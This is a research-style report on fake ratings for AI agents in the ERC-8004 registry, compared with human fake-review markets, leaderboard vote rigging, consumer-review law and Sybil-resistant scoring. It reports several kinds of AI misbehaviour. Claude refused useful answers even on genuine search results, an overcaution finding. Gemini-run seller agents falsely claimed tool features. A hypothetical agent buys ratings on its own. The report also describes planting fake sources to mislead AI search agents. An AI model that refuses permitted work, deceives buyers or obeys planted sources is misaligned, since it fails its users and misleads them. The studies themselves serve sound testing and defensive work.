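| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base have feedback only from flagged reviewers. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged addresses wrote 28,367 of the 29,444 feedback records. Ethereum, where a rating costs about twenty times as much as on Base, has far less feedback, and more than half of it comes from reviewers who weren't flagged.

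Very little of the feedback shows any sign that the reviewer used the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% of records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The share was 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. The few proofs that reviewers supplied are unchecked claims.

Some customers may have paid without attaching a proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for the payments themselves. Payments through x402 are normally transfers of USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, that the payer authorises in advance. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made any transfer of this kind during the study, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Even these reviewers may not have paid the agent they reviewed, because payments to anyone counted. But the test also excluded honest reviewers who used a free service, paid by another method or paid from a different address. The result shows that almost none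 of the feedback has a visible payment behind it, but not that almost all of it is false.

### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

The figures for flagged reviewers depend on a single signal, the source of each reviewer's first funds. A new address can't pay its own fees until someone sends it some of the chain's currency, and that first transfer stays on the public record. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder. If two reviewers' trails led to the same account, they put the reviewers in one group. The rule also works across chains, so an account that first funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base links the two.

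This would catch the principal with twenty new addresses, but it could also catch people with no connection to each other. Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and exchanges commonly pay out withdrawals from a few accounts. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are programs on the blockchain, but neither their main text nor their appendices mention excluding exchanges' accounts. Two honest customers of the same exchange could therefore count as a coordinated group, as could users of a wallet service that pays their first fees.

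The signal can also miss real groups. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 reviewer addresses, which the main test would miss because it excludes programs. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing the funding transactions back to the account that started them. Each of the 80 addresses gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction, which would be unlikely if they belonged to separate customers of an exchange.

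Behaviour like this is better evidence of coordination than a shared funder. The appendices also describe a group on each of the other chains. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 6,295 of those records came in its busiest 24 hours. In 87% of the group's records, the reviewer had already rated the same agent. But these are selected cases, and the appendices don't give the share of all flagged reviewers who behaved this way.

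Coordinated reviewers may also have aims other than promoting agents. In the group on BNB Smart Chain, 73% of the scores were exactly 70. The group's records cost about $92 at the median fee, and someone trying to make agents look good would probably not spend that on mediocre scores. The group might have been testing software or trying to make the registry look busy. A company that automatically checks thousands of agents from several addresses would also look like a Sybil group, even if all its scores were accurate.

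If flagged reviewers were mainly inflating scores, removing their feedback should lower the averages. Xiong and colleagues could test this only for agents that also had feedback from other reviewers. The median change was a drop of 11 points on Ethereum, a rise of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and a rise of 0.2 on Base. These changes are hard to interpret because an agent's average can mix different units. For example, if a reviewer enters 1 to report that an agent is reachable and the other ratings are out of a hundred, the 1 lowers the agent's average, and removing it raises the average.

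The best evidence of deliberate inflation comes from agents on Ethereum with a valid registration file and a declared service, the ones somebody might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents in this group that had any feedback. Removing their ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points among the agents that also had other feedback. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers concentrate on the most valuable agents. However, agents with a working service are also the most likely to have real customers, and satisfied customers who had withdrawn money from the same exchange would produce the same pattern. Repeating the analysis without known exchange accounts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

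### Other counts of the same registries

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June by OB-David, found a broadly similar shortage of reviewers. Of 34,338 agents, 95.2% had none. Of the 1,652 that had any, 1,473 had exactly one, so a single fake reviewer would match the number of existing reviewers for each of those agents.

OB-David examined who writes the feedback but didn't look for Sybils. Most of it comes from ordinary accounts, and registered agents rarely rate one another. People may therefore write most of the ratings, though software can also use an ordinary account. Busier agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David cautions that the link may not be causal. A principal who both runs an agent and praises it would produce the same correlation. In the replies, other users pointed out that agents may deal with each other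 in ways that leave no trace on Ethereum.

From the start, feedback came from a few addresses that each wrote several ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) records 980 pieces of feedback from 197 addresses, about five per address, close to the average of 4.9 that Xiong and colleagues found in May.

Two counts of the feedback on Base conflict. *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, published by TrustAgent, a company that sells scores for agents, counted 374,082 feedback records on 28 July. One agent had 280,882 of them, all from 62 addresses. The other agents had 93,200 in total, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found on Base in May, when no agent had more than 1,552. The registry never deletes feedback, so at least one count must be incomplete, or the two must have used different rules.

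TrustAgent also ran its own filter, which groups reviewers by first funder too, on a sample of 150 agents. It flagged only 8.8% of their records, compared with 92.6% in the earlier study. TrustAgent attributes the difference to how each study counted, since a few heavily rated agents dominate a count of all records but not a sample in which every agent is equally likely to be selected. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues also counted by agent and found that 86.8% of rated agents on Base had only flagged feedback. The two filters probably treat the same reviewers differently, or the mix of rated agents changed greatly between May and July. The share of fake reviewers on Base is therefore much less certain than the finding that their ratings lack evidence.

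### What a better score is worth

Cheap fake ratings matter only if someone can profit from them. Xiong and colleagues used the x402 payments that agents on Base had received to estimate how much money was at stake. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 was the fee for one rating, and the median agent had earned 259 times that amount.

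The real incomes are probably higher, because these figures leave out payments held in escrow and payments to wallets that several agents share. But a principal that inflates its own agent's score gains only the extra sales that the score brings in, minus the cost of any work it delivers, so an agent's past income doesn't measure what an attacker stands to gain.

For most agents today, a fake score can't bring in much money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 million payments by agents over 157 days on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. A fake score therefore has to attract a great many small purchases or one unusually large one to earn much. But a principal can afford to inflate the scores of hundreds of agents and wait for one of them to attract a large order.

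Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money. That depends on whether buyers act on the scores, and many buyers in these markets are also AI agents.

### Are AI buyers fooled?

Researchers have tested how AI buyers respond to false credentials, invented reviews and dishonest sellers, but apparently not yet how they respond to registry scores inflated by fake reviewers. The results vary greatly between models.

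*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. In their descriptions, some businesses listed awards and certificates they didn't have, or falsely claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted an invented review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, but the smaller models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent more payments to businesses that used fake credentials or reviews.

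All of these models are more than a year old, and the claims appeared in the sellers' own advertising, which a buyer has good reason to doubt. Every model in the experiment also strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. This could make reputation irrelevant, because a buyer that doesn't compare offers won't compare reputation scores either.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how strongly added wording in a product description influences a model's choice by finding the price increase that offsets it. The model chose between two products with the same star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one description had an extra sentence, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." The experimenters then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. For each of six kinds of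 added wording, the model chose the product with the wording at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Buecheler and colleagues point out that preferring the advertised product isn't necessarily irrational. The claim would be useful if it were true. The model couldn't check it, and many relying parties in ERC-8004 can't check such claims either. The full set of tests used GPT-4o, so the prices may not carry over to newer models.

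False endorsements from several places at once are closer to what a Sybil group produces. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), models searched the web for advice on which "skill" (an add-on that teaches an AI agent to do a task) to install. The experimenters had planted three fake sources recommending the same nonexistent skill. GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16 of 18 cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 17, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

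Claude's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because in ten scenarios involving the AI assistant OpenClaw, Claude also refused to give a useful answer when all the search results were genuine. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten of these clean cases, but recommended the fake skill in all ten once the planted sources appeared.

According to *ANTIDOTE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI systems that recommend products, enough reviews can change a product's ranking even if they mention none of its features. An attacker with many identities can easily supply such reviews because it doesn't have to know anything about the product.

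An AI buyer that ignored reputation would have to rely on what sellers write about themselves, and that can go badly even with recent models. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets with real data tools and had AI agents write the sellers' descriptions, instructing them only to get their tool selected more often. The buyers were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw no usage counts or vendor names, so they couldn't choose by reputation.

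With four of the five models that played the sellers, the buyers still found tools that worked. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose sellers claimed features their tools didn't have and copied the most popular rivals until the descriptions were almost identical. On the market for Amazon data, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. An honest record of which tools had worked would have helped the buyers there, so sellers would have had a reason to forge one.

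*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) showed buyers each seller's reputation. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over fifty rounds. One principal secretly ran three, six or nine of the sellers and used them to advertise poor cars as better ones. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive, and only buyers who had bought from that seller could vote. When one of the principal's sellers fell below a reputation of 0.3, the principal replaced that seller with a new identity that started at 0.8.

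Three dishonest sellers took less than 5% of revenue, whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. When nine sellers were dishonest, three quarters of the total, they took between 10% and 17%. The buyers still avoided most of the fraud in that case, but they bid about six times per round instead of ten.

Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while those of dishonest sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference systematically. A fixed cut-off of 0.7 would have excluded many of the dishonest sellers, though not their replacements, which had scores of 0.8 in their first rounds. The votes were genuine, but if the principal's identities had been able to vote for each other, as they can in ERC-8004, they could have kept their scores as high as those of the honest sellers.

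When six sellers were dishonest, Karten and colleagues also tried telling the Gemini buyers to compare each car's price with the usual range for its claimed quality, and to check whether the seller's reputation fitted the description. These instructions cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%. Fake votes would defeat the reputation check, but the price comparison doesn't depend on votes, so it would still catch a seller who charged too much for the claimed quality.

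## The trade in paid ratings and the laws against it

A principal can also pay other people to rate its agent. Each rater is then a separate person with their own account and money, and may really have bought the service. Tracing the first funds in each account would lead to different sources, and an identity check would confirm that twenty raters are twenty different people.

Paying people for ratings costs more than submitting ratings from addresses one controls. In 2014, sellers on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, paid an average of 28 to 38 cents for a fake purchase with a good rating, more than a hundred times the $0.0027 fee for submitting a rating on Base. As long as relying parties count ratings from any address, a principal has little reason to pay people. Paid ratings would become more attractive if relying parties began to ignore new or unverified addresses. Online shops have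 had such controls for years, and their sellers buy ratings from real people.

### What a fake customer costs

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, followed five websites where Taobao sellers hired people to pose as customers. Over two months, they recorded 219,165 jobs from more than 11,000 sellers, involving goods worth about $3.45 million. The worker paid through Taobao's escrow system, which holds a buyer's money until the buyer confirms delivery. Escrow protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but it does not stop a buyer and seller who are working together. The seller entered a parcel tracking number but usually sent nothing. The worker then confirmed delivery and gave top marks, and the website repaid the worker from money the seller had deposited, plus 80% of the commission.

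More than 90% of Taobao's buyer accounts had passed an identity check, and some jobs required a verified account. But the websites also sold accounts to workers for 20 to 50 cents each, so two verified accounts could have the same user.

Fake reviewers on Amazon usually worked for free products. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020, with an average of 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. Only about 15% of products came with an extra cash payment, which averaged $6.24. Amazon labelled the reviews "verified purchase" because the reviewers had bought the products.

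The seller gets much of the refund back as revenue from the sale, so a review costs it the product plus taxes and fees. The number of extra sales needed to cover that cost is

Q = (1 − λ + t + p + c) / (λ − c)

where λ is the seller's margin before fees as a share of the price, t is sales tax, p is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio set these charges at 6.56%, 2.9% and 8%. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, a review costs the seller $19.36 and each extra sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales pay for it. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.36 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At a given price, fake reviews therefore pay best for goods that are cheap to make.

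Serving one more customer costs most AI agents very little, so refunding reviewers is cheap. But Ramji and colleagues found that the average agent payment is nine cents, and a free service worth that little won't attract many reviewers, so the principal would have to pay them in cash. At 30 cents per rating, each rating would have to bring in more than three further nine-cent sales to cover its cost, even if the work cost nothing.

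### What bought ratings achieve

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio tracked the Amazon reviews and sales of about 1,500 products to see what sellers gained. Research assistants had collected the products from the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. Few of the products were new or badly rated. When sellers began recruiting reviewers, the median product had been on sale for about five months and had 45 reviews and a 4.5-star rating, slightly higher than its competitors' ratings. Some of those earlier reviews may have been bought too.

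After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and their average rating rose by about 0.11 stars. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, then fell once recruiting stopped.

Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews. Amazon's large purge of reviews in March 2020 allowed a better comparison. Sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around that time, and their products gained almost no reviews. The sales rank of these products (1 is the best seller) worsened by about 22%, while the rank of similar products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%. When He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio repeated the analysis with a made-up purge date four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared.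 The comparison group is small, but this is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales.

Some economists have argued that fake reviews can work like advertising. Sellers of good products gain most from being noticed, because satisfied customers come back or recommend them, so these sellers may buy the most reviews. The Amazon data mostly contradict this. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, average ratings fell below their original level and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Inflated ratings may have raised customers' expectations, so the one-star reviews may exaggerate how bad the products were, but those customers had still paid for something worse than they expected.

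Fake popularity on GitHub, where developers publish software, also seems to fade quickly. Users can star a project, and developers often consider the number of stars when choosing software. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, found that a 1% increase in suspected fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% more after a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the link between fake stars and new real stars turned slightly negative. The fake stars may not be the cause, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

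A brief boost in ratings is enough for a quick fraud. On GitHub, 84% of the projects with suspected fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days. Most were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, judging by their names and by similar projects that were still online. An agent's principal could likewise buy ratings, cheat the customers those ratings attract and register again before the bad ratings arrive.

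### Finding the buyers through shared raters

Sellers who buy reviews rely on a limited number of people willing to write them, so their products tend to share reviewers. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues used this overlap to look for the buyers instead of individual fake reviews. They linked any two products with a reviewer in common, then measured how many links each product had, how well connected its neighbours were, and how often those neighbours were linked to one another.

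They trained a model on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, which included both products from the Facebook groups and competitors not seen there:

| Information used | Review buyers flagged | Other products correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 86% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 34% | 79% |
| All of these | 83% | 88% |

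These results look better than they would in a whole market, because sellers had bought reviews for more than a third of the products in the study. In a market of 1,000 products where only 50 (5%) had bought reviews, the shared-reviewer model would flag about 40 of those 50 and 153 of the other 950. About four in five flagged products would therefore have no bought reviews. The model is accurate enough to decide which sellers to investigate, but not to penalise them automatically.

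*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can find paid reviewers using only public data. The method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. The method placed nearly a fifth of Amazon's five-star reviews up to 2023 within patterns of coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be honest, since a genuine customer can review a product during a campaign.

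The GitHub study searched for two patterns. In one, an account stars a single project and does nothing else. In the other, a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within 30 days. He, Kapravelos and colleagues found 6 million suspicious stars between July 2019 and December 2024. They narrowed the results to 18,617 projects with a sudden burst of such stars. In July 2024, these projects made up about a sixth of all projects that gained 50 or more stars that month.

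Nobody can check directly whether a particular star was bought, so the researchers tested their method in two indirect ways. The method found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. GitHub had also deleted 90% of the projects the method flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample. The second test is weaker than it looks, because GitHub may have deleted a project for containing malware, whether or not its stars were fake. The method also ignores small purchases by design, since it looks only at projects with at least 50 suspicious stars.

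These methods can detect raters only if they act together or work for several customers. A principal who asked twenty acquaintances for one rating each would probably leave no pattern to find. Anyone could search ERC-8004's public history for shared raters, but most rated agents have only one rater.

### Buying votes in rankings of AI models

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, relies on visitors' votes. A visitor enters a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a score r so that the chance of model a beating model b is roughly

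1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should therefore win about 64% of the time.

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. But Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could tell which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation, they needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated that moving up one place by this method takes more than 10,000 votes. The figures differ partly because Huang and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the promoted model appeared to take part. With more than 190 models on the site, that was about one comparison in a hundred.

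Min and colleagues found a more efficient attack that uses the other 99 as well. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still help the promoted one. For example, if the promoted model's closest rival has beaten a third model, a vote against that third model makes the rival's win count for less and lowers the rival's score. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 dishonest votes of this kind moved a model up about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker used the same number of votes but tried to influence only the comparisons that included the model. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are being compared. In a smaller simulation where a program had to guess, the gain averaged three to five places.

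None of the defences that Min and colleagues tested stopped every attack. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test for unusual voting caught some other attacks, but its detection rate against one fell to 20% when about a fifth of the attacker's votes were normal. Throwing out votes for unlikely winners still left gains of six or seven places.

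Chatbot Arena also limits how often people can vote and tries to block bots. These controls make a large attack by one person harder, but they do less against a group of paid voters, because a hundred people could supply a thousand votes by casting ten each. Both studies only simulated attacks, so they don't show that anyone has bought votes.

### When a language model writes the review

Language models can write a convincing review in seconds, but writing was never the main expense in these markets. Sellers on Amazon mainly paid for the product, and sellers on Taobao could give workers a text to post. An AI-written review still needs an account and, for Amazon's "verified purchase" label, a purchase. The savings are larger on sites where anyone can post without buying, but they hardly matter in ERC-8004, where a rating is a number and any written explanation is optional.

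AI-written reviews are likely to do the most harm to detectors that rely on wording. The text-only model in the Amazon study missed 44% of the review buyers, and it was tested on products whose sellers recruited reviewers in 2019 and 2020, before good AI writing was cheap. Its accuracy against reviews written by today's language models may be very different. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues warned that paid reviewers could avoid any phrases that filters began to look for. Language models make this easier. It is harder to hide that products share reviewers, because rewriting a review doesn't change who posted it.

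Even a perfect detector of AI writing could not reliably identify fake reviews, because honest customers may ask a model to tidy up their complaints and paid reviewers may write every word themselves.

AI agents could also do the rest of the fake customer's job, including browsing, paying and confirming delivery. A job on the Taobao websites took a person about five minutes. But if one principal ran all the agents, they would again be Sybil identities, and the methods for tracing common ownership might detect them.

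### What the laws forbid

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* explains that businesses may not create or buy reviews from people who haven't used the product, or offer a reward on condition that a review is positive or negative. Offering refunds for five-star reviews therefore breaks the rule even if the reviewer used the product and liked it. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025), the rule also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers. Bought GitHub stars look similar, but neither the FTC nor a court has decided whether the ban covers them.

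A UK law that took effect in April 2025 makes it automatically illegal to post or obtain fake reviews, or to publish paid reviews without clearly labelling them as paid. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, according to Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement on Fake and Misleading Reviews*. Websites that publish reviews must also take "reasonable and proportionate steps" against fakes, and the CMA expects more from larger and riskier sites, according to Cripps' *Fake reviews*.

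European Union law has similar bans, which national authorities have enforced since 2022. A business may not submit false consumer reviews or commission someone else to do so. It also may not claim that its reviews come from real customers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check.

### Enforcement and deterrence

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of its Consumer Reviews Rule but has brought few cases. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the conduct the FTC described included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the rule. At the time, DLA Piper (2025) counted only one FTC case alleging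 a violation, and that case was mainly about false claims about how much customers could earn. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes another complaint, against Premium Home Service, that asks for civil penalties.

The CMA began by advising firms. It checked more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). That figure doesn't show whether fake reviews became less common. On 27 March 2026, the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new law, investigating five businesses in fields ranging from funerals to food delivery. It has not concluded that any of the five broke the law, according to its *Fake and misleading reviews*.

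Large fines deter little if sellers don't expect to be caught. Suppose a court counted each bought review as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty. If one bought review in 10,000 were penalized this way, the expected fine would be $5.31 per review, which would add about a quarter to the $19.36 cost of a review for the $25 product. The same risk would strongly deter most agents on Base, where Xiong and colleagues found a median total income of $0.70. But an authority has to find the principal and be able to collect the fine. ERC-8004 doesn't require a name, and many principals may be abroad. On Amazon, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio identified the sellers of about 70% of the products from US trademark records, and 84% of those products had sellers in China.

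A marketplace can punish sellers without going to court, but few of the sellers in the Taobao study were penalised for buying ratings. Xu and colleagues identified 4,109 shops that had hired fake customers, and these shops' reputations had grown at least ten times as fast as those of ordinary shops. Taobao penalised 89 of them (2.2%) by closing the shop or resetting its reputation to zero.

Amazon did better at removing reviews, but it was slow. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers were seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook. Half of the deleted reviews had been online for at least 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The purge in March 2020 suggests that fast removal works, because sellers who recruited around that time gained almost nothing. Amazon could also have moved offending products down its search results, but they kept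 most of their improved position for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

Nobody can delete a rating from ERC-8004, but a relying party can immediately stop counting it. If many relying parties did so within days, a principal that bought ratings would get little for its money. But the relying parties would need to share their suspicions, and a false accusation would spread just as quickly.

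### When the reviewer or the seller is an AI agent

If a company pays twenty people to praise an AI agent that it offers to the public, the rules on paid reviews should apply as they would for a vacuum cleaner, because the company is the business and the agent's work is its product. The authorities have not yet decided such a case, or any of the harder questions below.

One open question is whether a number in a blockchain registry counts as a consumer review. An ERC-8004 rating may have no text, and the person or agent reading it may not be a consumer. The UK and EU rules protect consumers, so they may not help a company when another company's fake ratings mislead its purchasing agent. If the agent was shopping for a private individual, a regulator could argue that the ratings deceived that person.

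It is also unclear how these laws apply to reviews written by an AI agent. The FTC's warnings refer to individuals who never used a product, but an agent can use a data service hundreds of times and measure its errors more accurately than a person could. A truthful rating from such an agent isn't fake in the ordinary sense. But if its principal received a refund in exchange for a positive rating, the refund would closely resemble the payments the FTC forbids. The EU's ban on commissioning false reviews refers to "another legal or natural person", and an AI agent is neither. However, a company that used its own agent to post false reviews would probably count as posting them itself.

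Responsibility is harder to assign if a principal tells its agent to find more customers and the agent decides to buy ratings. A regulator might hold the principal liable because the agent was working for it, or ask whether the principal should have foreseen and prevented the purchase. It might also pursue the maker of the underlying model. DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 the FTC issued an order clearing an AI company of responsibility for reviews, despite an earlier settlement, but that order concerned a writing tool, not an agent that bought ratings on its own.

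The duty to take reasonable steps against fake reviews is hard to apply to the registry, because ERC-8004 has no operator who can remove a rating. But a website that displays the registry's scores can leave suspicious ratings out of its averages, and a regulator may decide that it has to.

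## Scoring rules that limit fake endorsers

A registry that can't keep fake reviewers out can still limit how much their ratings count. Xiong and colleagues suggest replacing ERC-8004's plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings, so that a single extreme rating does almost no harm. But a principal with enough addresses can outvote the honest reviewers.

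### Why a median is not enough

The median is the middle rating when all ratings are sorted. An attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control it, but this isn't much of an obstacle when each one costs a fraction of a cent.

Suppose an agent has ten honest ratings of 70. Ten fake ratings of 100 raise the median to 85, halfway between the two middle ratings, and an eleventh raises it to 100. A mean with ratings capped at 100 needs twenty fake ratings to reach 90, so the median is easier to inflate that far. But a few fake ratings affect the median less. Five lift the capped mean from 70 to 80, while the median doesn't move until the tenth. The median also resists smears better. If the ten honest ratings are 90, three fake zeros pull the mean below 70, but the median stays at 90 until the attacker has added ten.

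None of this helps the typical agent, which has a single rating. If that rating is 70, two fake ratings of 100 raise the median to 100, and on Base they cost about half a cent. One principal can pose as many reviewers, so counting each reviewer only once doesn't help either, and the limit has to apply to principals instead.

### Capping each funding source

Xiong and colleagues propose grouping reviewers who share a first funder or an attested identity and capping each group's total influence. They also propose extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every address in the owner's group. In the example, twenty fake reviewers with the same first funder would raise the average from 70 to 72.7 instead of 90 if their group counted as one rating.

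A principal that knows about the cap can fund its addresses separately, for instance by withdrawing cryptocurrency to them from several exchanges. It can also fund them all from one large exchange, where they are hidden among those of other customers. If the registry treats all of that exchange's customers as one group, thousands of honest reviewers share a single vote. If it exempts the exchange, the fake reviewers count in full.

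Separate funding makes the attack more expensive. Accounts sold to fake customers on Taobao went for 20 to 50 cents each. If each address cost as much, twenty ratings would cost $4 to $10 instead of five cents. That would deter a principal whose agent earns less than a dollar, but not one who expects a large order. Xiong and colleagues have not tested their proposal against attackers who adapt to it.

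Attackers find it harder to adapt when a score uses only the lowest of several signals, because inflating one signal doesn't help while another stays low. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) applies this idea to authors and their papers. In simulations with synthetic data, networks of fake identities, groups trading praise and floods of generated papers all lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. However, the ranking also reflected the quality of honest authors' work less accurately. In an agent registry, the lowest signal for most honest newcomers would probably be the length of their record.

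### Why scores that treat everyone alike fail

Better averages can't solve the problem completely, because they still treat all participants alike. Loiseau (2016) calls such scores symmetric in his lecture slides, *Network Economics*: if participants swap labels, their scores swap with them and nothing else changes. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that under any symmetric score that ranks some participants above others, an attacker can improve its rank by creating Sybil identities.

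The reason is that an attacker could copy the entire market, creating one new identity for every participant and having the copies rate one another exactly as the originals did. The copy of the top-rated agent would then have the same score as the original, because the two differ only in their labels. At the median fee, duplicating all 122,798 feedback records that Xiong and colleagues found on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copied agents. Attackers rarely need to copy the whole market. According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

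Copying the market fails as an attack if the score starts from a particular participant. A relying party that has dealt with some of the original agents has no connection to any of the copies, so it can give them all a score of zero. The same agent then has different scores for different relying parties, and a relying party that hasn't dealt with any agents has no starting point.

### EigenTrust and its trusted peers

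A network can also give every member the same total amount of trust to assign. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina did this for file sharing, where malicious members (called peers) were sending out fake files. Each peer i counts its good downloads from peer j, subtracts the bad ones and sets negative results to zero. It then divides each result by the sum of its results for all peers, so that its trust values c(i,j) add up to 1. Otherwise, a malicious peer could give its friends as much trust as it liked.

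A peer's global score t(j) depends on who trusts it and on how much others trust them:

t(j) = (1 − a) × [c(1,j)t(1) + … + c(n,j)t(n)] + a × p(j)

Here p(j) is a fixed share of trust for a few peers that the designers consider reliable, such as the network's founders, and zero for everyone else. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much these pre-trusted peers count. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

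The result equals the share of time a random walker would spend at each peer. At each step, the walker usually moves to a peer that the current one trusts, but with probability a it returns to a pre-trusted peer. Without these returns, a walker that entered a group whose members trusted only one another would never leave, and the group would end up with all the trust.

The returns limit what an attacker gains from fake peers but don't eliminate it. Suppose a is 0.2 and pre-trusted peer P puts all its trust in honest peer H. H puts 90% of its trust in P and 10% in M, a malicious peer that once sent it a good file. If M trusts nobody, the algorithm counts its trust as going to P, and M's score is 3.4% of the total. If M creates a second peer and the two trust only each other, M's score rises to 8.4% and the pair holds 15.1%. EigenTrust is therefore not Sybil-proof, as Prost also notes. But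 adding more fake peers can't push the group above 15.1%, because its total depends on how much trust honest peers place in it.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers, up to 70% of the network. When the malicious peers acted separately, fake files fell to about 10% of downloads, and roughly half of those were honest peers' mistakes. The simulation assumed the scores were calculated correctly. In the real design, peers calculate one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group with more than 40% of the network could change the scores. This would matter less for ERC-8004 because anyone can use its public data to check the calculation.

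The scheme depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers. If one of them belonged to a malicious group, the walker would keep returning to that group. Kamvar and colleagues therefore advise choosing very few, but whoever chooses them then has much of the power of a central authority.

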